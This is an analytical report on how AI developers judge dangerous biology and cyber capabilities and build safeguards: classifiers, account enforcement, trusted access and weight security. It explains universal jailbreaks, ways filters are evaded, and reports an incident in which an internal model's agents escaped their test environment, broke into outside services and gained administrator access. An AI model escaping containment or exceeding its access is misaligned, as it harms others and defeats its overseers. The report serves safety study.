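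OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. It reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that improvements that look minor individually can together push a model past the threshold.

This reasoning avoids the risk that a developer who compares each model only with the one before will report "no significant change" every time and still end up well past the threshold. Anthropic had the same worry about one of its biology tests, and mentioned a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual change hides the fact that a model has crossed the threshold. But once a developer has treated one borderline model as High, the same argument applies to every stronger model after it, whether or not anyone has learned more about what those models let a novice do. OpenAI went on to treat the GPT-5 series as High in biology too.

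### What novices managed in a laboratory

Proxy tests had suggested that models could be very useful to novices. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). But it was unclear whether someone without training could use such answers to carry out laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people to have either internet access alone or internet access plus AI models. The participants did laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

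In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.759). With only about 77 people in each group and so few completing the tasks, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure.

The finer measures gave stronger signs that AI helped. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with the AI group ahead in 16 of 17 smaller comparisons. A statistical model of how far participants progressed put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

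Anthropic's uplift trial and this one had such different results partly because they measured different things. Anthropic's participants wrote plans, and the model could write much of a plan for them. Hong and colleagues' participants had to handle cells and equipment, and a correct instruction helped only if they could carry it out. Anthropic had already acknowledged that it didn't know how much hands-on skill matters, or how uplift in its own trial would correspond to uplift in the real world.

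The laboratory trial makes it less likely that mid-2025 models gave most novices a large advantage. It doesn't show that those models were below the threshold, since a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, more money or more practice. It also didn't test 2026 models, which are considerably stronger.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models had quickly come to score near the top on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A developer can't use such high scores to show that a model is below the threshold, and the laboratory trial suggests that they aren't enough to show that it has crossed the threshold either.

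### GPT-5.3-Codex passes every warning mark

In cybersecurity, developers can test something much closer to the dangerous act, because a model can attack a copy of a real program on the developer's own computers. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required finding usable flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each of these skills and set "canary thresholds", scores that a model would have to reach before OpenAI considered it possibly High.

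In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach all three. The table compares it with its predecessor, which OpenAI had kept below High because it was not consistent enough.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and using flaws | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
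| Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | Complete attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The gap on the consistency test was small. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so three percentage points is about three of the 102 runs. The improvement on simulated networks was larger, but OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded in any of 16 attempts. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected target would have.

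OpenAI described good results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. A developer can therefore rule out High capability if a model does poorly on any of the tests. Good results on all three remove that reason for ruling it out, but they don't show that the model is High. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule this out, although it had not shown that the model was High.

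Outside tests gave some reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. Irregular, a security company, ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks in which the model must plan, keep to constraints and recover from setbacks. The model completed none of the attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High designation a "conservative deployment posture" and describes the model as strong at well-defined tasks but weak at long plans.

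### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the previous night that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This first finding came after a few days of test results and expert assessments, and OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary. Before any further tests, it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

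On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Part of the evidence was its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test has 41 flaws, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

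OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that some of the test material had been in the model's training data and the model was partly reproducing memorized answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different flaw that had already been published. It received full marks, but a model that can only reproduce published attacks is much less dangerous than one that can invent new ones.

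OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra produced complete attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less computation. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have remembered them from its training data.

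The expert assessments came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, it ran commands on the computer itself, and in the operating system test, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement, with the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rising from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on that benchmark. On a set of challenges using real software and hardware, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the highest level.

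OpenAI had to judge whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's targets counted as the "many" systems in its definition of Critical. Its conclusion seems reasonable because the successes were on some of the best-defended software in common use, though they don't mean that Astra can break into every system.

By September OpenAI had also retired two of the three tests behind the High decision in February, capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench, because they had saturated and were no longer informative.

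A determination applies to one threshold, not to the model as a whole. Astra met one threshold, but OpenAI reached different conclusions about three others. In biology, the company couldn't rule out High because Astra exceeded the marks on three of four tests, two of which might be saturated, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It ruled out Critical in biology after Astra fell short on four tests of biological prediction, though it called the cut-offs provisional and had set them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It also placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

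### Deciding under doubt: a worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a cut-off of 60 points on a test marks the dangerous level. A model scores 57, with a 95% error range from 50 to 64. Its true score is probably below the cut-off, but if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 20% chance that it is above.

The developer can then compare the two possible mistakes. It should switch on the safeguards if

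p × L > C

where p is the chance that the model has crossed, L is the harm that the safeguards would avert if it has, and C is the cost of the safeguards, which is wasted if the model hasn't crossed.

Suppose that a successful attack would do $200 billion of damage, that a model past the threshold would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack, and that the safeguards would prevent half of these attacks. L is then $100 million. Suppose also that C, the cost of the safeguards, is $8 million, including computing power, delay and blocked legitimate work. If p, the probability that the model is past the threshold, is 20%, then p × L is $20 million. This exceeds C, so the developer should switch on the safeguards even though the model is probably below the threshold. The safeguards would be worthwhile at any p above 8%.

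The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | p | p × L | Decision at C = $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 57, range 50 to 64 | 20% | $20 million | Switch on |
| More testing narrows the range to 55 to 59 | 0.2% | $0.2 million | Leave off |
| Better prompting raises the score to 60, range 53 to 67 | 50% | $50 million | Switch on |
| Original score, but the added chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $2 million | Leave off |

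More testing can spare a developer from adding safeguards it doesn't need. But if the test hasn't drawn out the model's full ability, the score will be too low, and a narrow range around it will give false comfort. The problem in the last row is harder because the decision can depend on the chance of an attack, which no capability test measures. The example also assumes that the cut-off corresponds to real danger, which the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt for biology.

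Early preparation also lowers C. Once a developer has built and tested a filter, as Anthropic had before it released Opus 4, C no longer includes the expense or delay of building it.

### The case against precautionary findings

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has made no claim about what its model can do. It gets credit for caution, and nobody can prove it wrong. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its chief scientist warned that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists make biological weapons, Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A reader could not tell from "might" whether the chance was 5% or 50%. OpenAI's precautionary treatment of its models in biology began with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and still applied to Astra 14 months later.

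But waiting for proof would be dangerous. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that waited for such a trial to finish before applying safeguards would have run its models without them for months, and the result would have described models it had already replaced.

This is a good argument for switching on safeguards early, but not for being vague about the model. A developer can act on a doubtful finding and still publish its scores and cut-offs, its estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and the evidence that would change its conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI have done some of this. Anthropic published the cut-offs for its uplift trial, though it withholds some other cut-offs and results as too sensitive. OpenAI has said that further laboratory studies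 may overturn its High finding for Astra in biology.

Developers can resolve some doubtful findings. Google DeepMind took three months to conclude that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below its critical level for weapons. OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firm finding on Astra's hacking ability, because a working attack on well-defended software is direct evidence and the company could obtain it on its own computers. In biology, researchers need months in a laboratory and must use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, so a developer may well replace a model before anyone settles what it could do.

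## Turning the decision into limits on users

Anthropic's policy specified what ASL-3 had to achieve for Claude Opus 4, but not how to achieve it. The Deployment Standard, the part of ASL-3 that concerns users, requires protections that withstand persistent misuse. To build a filter that met this requirement, Anthropic had to decide which attackers to expect, what help they would need, and how many harmless questions it was willing to block.

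Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted this requirement. Anthropic thought nobody could put a well-grounded number on the risk, so it took a qualitative approach. It would identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals make and use a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way of each. It acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, for example as requiring defences that never fail, but rejected that reading partly because the policy also calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which are needed only if some attacks succeed. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't settle how big the obstacles have to be, and Anthropic both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it.

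### The seven criteria of the Deployment Standard

The table shows the standard's seven criteria and the main measures Anthropic listed under each for Opus 4.

| Criterion | What the standard asks for | Anthropic's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A compelling case that the company has mapped the ways someone could misuse the model catastrophically | Work with Deloitte, SecureBio and other outside experts |
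| Defence in depth | Several layers, each meant to catch what gets past the one before | Refusal training, real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, a bug bounty and threat intelligence |
| Red-teaming | Evidence that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Attacks on the classifiers during research, before release and through the bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Repairs quick enough that a breach doesn't meaningfully help an attacker | Retraining the classifiers on variations of a reported attack |
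| Monitoring | Evidence, chosen in advance, that the risk is still acceptable, and regular reviews | Later review of conversations, the bounty, and contractors who watch forums and black markets |
| Trusted users | Rules for giving some users a less restricted model, with other controls to compensate | Vetting, followed by exemptions from some filters |
| Third-party environments | An account of how the model meets the other criteria on a partner's platform | The same classifiers and access rules on every platform |

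The threat model determined most of the other choices. Experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails. The company concluded that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. It therefore focused the ASL-3 measures on universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one can get help repeatedly. It didn't design the measures to withhold single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

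In its 2025 paper on the classifiers, Anthropic uses a simple model to show why universal jailbreaks matter. Suppose a weapon takes N steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. (The most successful human attacker of an early filter got detailed answers to six of ten questions.) The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 20. A universal jailbreak pushes the 60% towards 100%, so the number of steps no longer offers protection. The model is too optimistic in some ways, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because steps aren't independent, a partial answer may be enough, and an attacker can look up some steps elsewhere.

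Anthropic also admits that its protection is weaker in two cases it considers less likely, where someone needs only a little help or takes a route to a weapon that the company didn't study.

For rapid remediation, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of a reported attack and trains the classifier to block them. In a trial on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and an hour or two to evaluate it, though deployment can take days. The new classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9% before the retraining.

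Anthropic came closest to giving a number for the whole system when it discussed monitoring. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Such interruptions would seriously hinder an attacker who needs steady advice for months. But someone who waited for a day when a jailbreak was available could ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, so the figure is reassuring only if Anthropic is right that attackers need sustained help.

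Outsiders can't check all seven criteria equally well. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal, along with its documentation on third-party environments.

### How Anthropic makes a constitutional classifier

The real-time classifiers are the central layer of this defence. To build them, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to the threat model, and clearly permitted. In an example for chemical weapons, permitted uses include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while prohibited uses include helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The list includes permitted uses because a classifier trained only on prohibited examples may learn to block the whole subject.

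Next, Anthropic has a model without refusal training write questions in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by adding known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. Anthropic also adds harmless questions and answers from contractors.

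Anthropic then trains language models on these examples. In the 2025 design, one classifier checks questions and another checks answers as the main model writes them. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises the gap between this estimate and the correct label at every token, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

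In use, the system stops an answer as soon as p goes above a set threshold. It can't undo a stop, so one mistaken spike in p cuts off a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore gradually changes the training to penalise the highest value p has reached so far, as well as its current value.

The last step is to choose the threshold for refusing a request. For the 2025 version, Anthropic first limited how many harmless requests the system could refuse, then chose the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. The share of attacks it could stop therefore depended on how many mistaken refusals the company would accept. This is one reason why frameworks that require "sufficient" safeguards rarely specify a catch rate.

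The figures from 2025 describe two versions of the system. Invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a practical version for chemical weapons and tested it only with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled) and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

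### Why a cheap filter needs a second check

Even a low rate of wrongful flags causes trouble when almost nobody is doing anything dangerous. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, and 10 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average it will catch 9.5 of the 10 harmful requests, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is actually harmful is

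9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

or about 1 in 1,050. If the service blocks everything the filter flags, it will refuse more than a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If it sends them all to human reviewers who spend five minutes on each, they will need more than 800 hours.

A second, more careful check can sort the flagged requests. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares three arrangements for the same 10 million requests.

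| Arrangement | Requests that get the second check | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first filter alone | None | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| The same filter, then the second check | About 10,000 | 9.0 | 100 |
| A looser first filter that catches 99% and wrongly flags 5.5%, then the second check | About 550,000 | 9.4 | 5,500 |

In the second arrangement, human reviewers would need about nine hours. The second check can also be expensive, because it runs on few requests. If it costs 100 times as much per request as the first filter, using it on 10,000 requests adds about 10% to the bill, whereas using it on every request would cost 100 times as much as the first filter alone.

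But the second check can't catch anything the first filter missed, and it makes some mistakes of its own. The third arrangement shows why a developer might loosen the first filter. This arrangement blocks almost as many harmful requests as the first filter alone, but wrongly refuses only a little over half as many requests.

Anthropic's newer system works like the third arrangement. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the main model already computes while answering. The probe sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier, built on a small Claude model, which reads the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless on its own. The system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

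In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter classifies actual traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, so it cleared about 99 of every 100 requests the probe had escalated.

The next table shows how the design developed. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

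| System | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
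| A probe first, then the larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in efficiency. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Refusals improved less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. It compares the new rate of 0.05% with the original research version's 0.38%, but the previous generation in the table had already reached 0.073%. There is little evidence that the final system is harder to attack than the one before it, because even at the earlier system's rate, testers would have found only one or two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts.

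These figures describe a filter for a narrow set of weapons questions. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. They cover offensive hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers, known as distillation. Anthropic reported that these classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%. An update that August cut the biology interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)).

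When one of these classifiers flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system notifies the user. A user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though a weaker one, which makes broad filters easier to tolerate.

Fable 5 also restricted help with developing frontier language models, and Anthropic at first hid this restriction. It later made the restriction visible and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). Hiding a restriction makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it, but legitimate users then cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the safeguard.

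### OpenAI's layers for biology

OpenAI also used a two-stage filter when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. It first sorted biological content into three main categories. Weaponisation covers help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual use covers practical help that vaccine researchers may also need, with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents. Low-risk dual use covers general scientific explanation.

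The model is trained to refuse any help with weaponisation and to withhold practical detail on dual-use work, in line with OpenAI's June 2025 plan. Because this training sometimes fails, two automated checks cover all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first flags content about biology. A slower reasoning model then places the flagged content in one of the categories and determines whether the user may see it.

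In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and about 74% of what it flagged was about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of dangerous content, and about 65% of its flags were correct. The 65% figure doesn't apply to everyday use, where dangerous requests are far rarer than in a test set built from difficult cases. As the example of the 10 million requests shows, the share of correct flags depends on how common dangerous requests are.

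The next layer in the same OpenAI plan is enforcement at the level of accounts instead of single messages. For ChatGPT agent, the human reviewers include experts on biological threats, and OpenAI also tries to catch banned users who return and people who spread their questions over several accounts.

Counting flags across an account helps because an attacker would need to ask many questions. Suppose a user sends 30 harmless requests through the first filter in the example. The chance of at least one wrongful flag is about 3%, but the chance of three or more is about 4 in a million. A user who sends 30 harmful requests would average 28 or 29 flags. Three flags are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than one.

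This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but in two important cases they aren't. A universal jailbreak can get all 30 harmful requests past the filter, which is a reason to have humans and slower monitors check for attacks it missed. A virologist may also set off the filter every day because her ordinary work resembles what it is designed to detect. That is a reason to treat some users differently.

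To review patterns, a developer also has to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it uses the data only for safety and logs each time a person views it. Legitimate customers still lose some privacy because of a few possible attackers.

### Cybersecurity and higher-risk accounts

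In cybersecurity, a request reveals less about the user's intentions. A company that asks a model to find a flaw in its own software may use the same words as someone planning to break into it, so OpenAI relies more on what it knows about the account.

To limit cyber misuse of Astra, OpenAI trains the model to refuse disallowed requests, runs automated classifiers, and later detects and disrupts abuse. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving fewer for the other safeguards to stop.

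OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. It also lets its monitors consider more context for these users, because someone can divide an attack into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what makes an account higher risk, or how a user could contest the judgement. Attackers could learn to avoid the exact criteria if OpenAI published them, but without them, a security researcher whom the company misjudges would have trouble finding out why the model has become less helpful.

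OpenAI also monitors whether Astra itself does something unauthorised. If this monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the customer is using Astra through the programming interface, the task ends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the safeguards may also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running tasks.

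### Trusted access

Trusted access is part of the safeguards because it lets a developer restrict the public more tightly without stopping the vaccine researchers and security teams who need the same abilities. The ASL-3 standard allows a less restricted version only if other controls give equivalent assurance. For Opus 4, Anthropic considered exemptions from certain classifier actions for organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. It continued to monitor how approved customers used the model, and could turn the filters back on.

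An exemption makes a customer's access key a target, because someone who steals it doesn't need a jailbreak. The safety of an exemption therefore depends partly on how well the customer guards its own systems. Anthropic considered abuse through stolen keys unlikely, because it monitors exempt users and has contractors look for leaked keys.

The table shows how the two companies have divided access, and how far each arrangement had got when they announced it.

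| Arrangement | What users get | Who gets it | State when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Exemptions from certain classifier actions | Vetted organisations | In force |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Detailed answers on dual-use biology, with weaponisation still blocked | Vetted customers in areas such as biodefence | Planned; OpenAI was still building it |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Fable 5 model without its cyber safeguards | Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders | In force |
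| Claude Fable 5 for biology, June 2026 | Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber ones | A small number of researchers | Planned |
| Daybreak Blue, August 2026 | OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for security work | Approved defenders | In force |
| Daybreak Red, August 2026 | Specialised cyber models for higher-risk research | Approved defenders, under closer control | In force |
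| Astra's advanced cyber functions, September 2026 | Help with advanced security work | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | Planned |

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Their successors follow the same pattern, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card, points out that Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. A developer can therefore serve both groups without training two models. It can also remove the restrictions in one field while keeping them in another. For example, it can lift the biology restrictions for a biologist but keep those on breaking into computers, which a biologist doesn't need to do.

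The safety of the public version, Fable 5, depends on the filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* claims that Mythos 5 is better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, but that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique offensive ability. If both claims are right, the difference comes entirely from the safeguards, and anyone who fully defeated them would have Mythos 5.

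OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, loosens restrictions by changing either the filters or the model. Many defenders had found that models from several companies refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At its August launch, Daybreak Blue offered approved users GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version built to refuse less. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that this version can find unknown flaws and develop chains of attacks that exploit them. It needs stricter conditions of use because it is trained to refuse less.

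OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users later. The cyber results that OpenAI published on 1 September came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so the default public version would do less for a user than they show. Starting with a few testers lets the company find mistakes while few people can exploit them. But defenders have to wait for a tool that could help them fix serious flaws before attackers find them.

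Some Daybreak customers use the models through security products and services from partners OpenAI has approved, including Cisco and PwC. Depending on the work, the conditions can include identity checks and a defined scope for testing, according to OpenAI's press release in Pipeline. Working through partners brings the models to many more defenders, but OpenAI then has to rely on those partners to know who their clients are and whether those clients have the right to test a system.

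Vetting also tends to favour organisations that are well known and have the resources to apply. A small water utility may need more help with its defences than a large bank but have no security staff to apply for access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. The money makes access cheaper, but a utility that wants the more sensitive functions still has to pass additional checks (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*).

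## Protecting the weights and restricting the developer's own use

Limits on users work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where there is no classifier to check the answers and the developer can't close the thief's account. The model's trained refusals would come with the weights, but Anthropic acknowledges that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, would probably remove them easily. The thief would then have the long, uninterrupted access that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

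User filters also don't address harm that starts inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model. The model's agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

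### The attackers that ASL-3 covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table shows which attackers this includes.

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can devise new attacks using zero-day exploits |
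| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic excludes the most capable outsiders because it expects tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This fits the ASL-3 threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training. But this reasoning holds only if the thief keeps the weights to itself. If a state agency stole them and then leaked or sold them, the terrorist groups on the covered list could get the model without attacking Anthropic.

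### The change to insider coverage

Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of employees on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Both the old and new versions cover "internal employees", but the new one added a footnote limiting the phrase to "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. The footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access.

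"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. An engineer who knows nothing about hacking counts as sophisticated if she can request an hour's access to the right system. The standard therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. The timing supports him, because the old wording would have required Anthropic to show on the day of release that it was highly protected against employees with access. Anthropic hasn't shown publicly that it could have done so.

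Anthropic doesn't explain in the footnote why it excludes insiders, though it promises stronger protections against them as it prepares for higher security levels. It excludes state programmes because they gain little from the model, but that reason doesn't apply to insiders, because an employee could sell the weights to someone who would gain a lot. A better defence would be that some employees have to work on these systems, and that stopping a determined person with legitimate access is very hard. That could justify a lower standard, but Anthropic could also have kept the old standard and published how far it fell short.

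### How the security controls work

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. They address six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, expansion of limited access, and data theft.

Anthropic uses two-party control for access to the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker therefore can't reach the weights just by taking over a single account. The control also gives Anthropic some protection against the insiders its standard doesn't cover, though two employees acting together could still defeat it, as could one who gives a convincing false reason.

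Limits on outgoing data slow theft because the weights are large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, during which staff may notice the traffic and block it. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need more than two days.

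In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on data leaving its systems preliminary. It expected to lower them enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker already deep in its systems. Eventually it may keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The work had one immediate benefit because Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

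Software control means that company devices run only approved programs, which Anthropic says blocks "less sophisticated malware". Anthropic also requires extra review of some changes to the code that protects the weights, and uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would help a company keep up with fast attacks, but a model that makes mistakes or acts against instructions can also weaken the protection of the weights.

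The standard requires plans for auditing both the design of the security programme and how well the company carries it out. Outside auditors examined the initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements before Anthropic activated it. Anthropic also pays specialists to attack its systems and holds several general security certifications. It expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees working on security and reported 5.2%, including those in "security-adjacent" roles.

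Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some systems or people were exempt from parts of the standard even while it was in force. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions there were or what they covered, so outsiders can't tell how much they matter.

In the framework it applies to Astra, OpenAI instead lists security practices for High models, such as strict limits on access, approval by several people for critical changes, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. OpenAI says these should protect against both external and internal adversaries, but it doesn't specify which ones. Anthropic's list of exclusions drew criticism partly because it was specific. OpenAI's framework lists no security practices for Critical models.

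### OpenAI's pauses and the controls on Astra

Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous, mainly internal deployment and large training runs. According to Diario TI, it was not monitoring for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

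For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It announced the length of the pause on 18 August but gave no start or end date. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and included some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the incident.

The finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical led to separate restrictions. The table shows how they developed alongside the wider pauses.

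| Date in 2026 | Paused or held back | Allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Code execution and internet-capable tools for frontier models in research clusters; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Work that OpenAI had checked and cleared |
| 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Astra work that met them |
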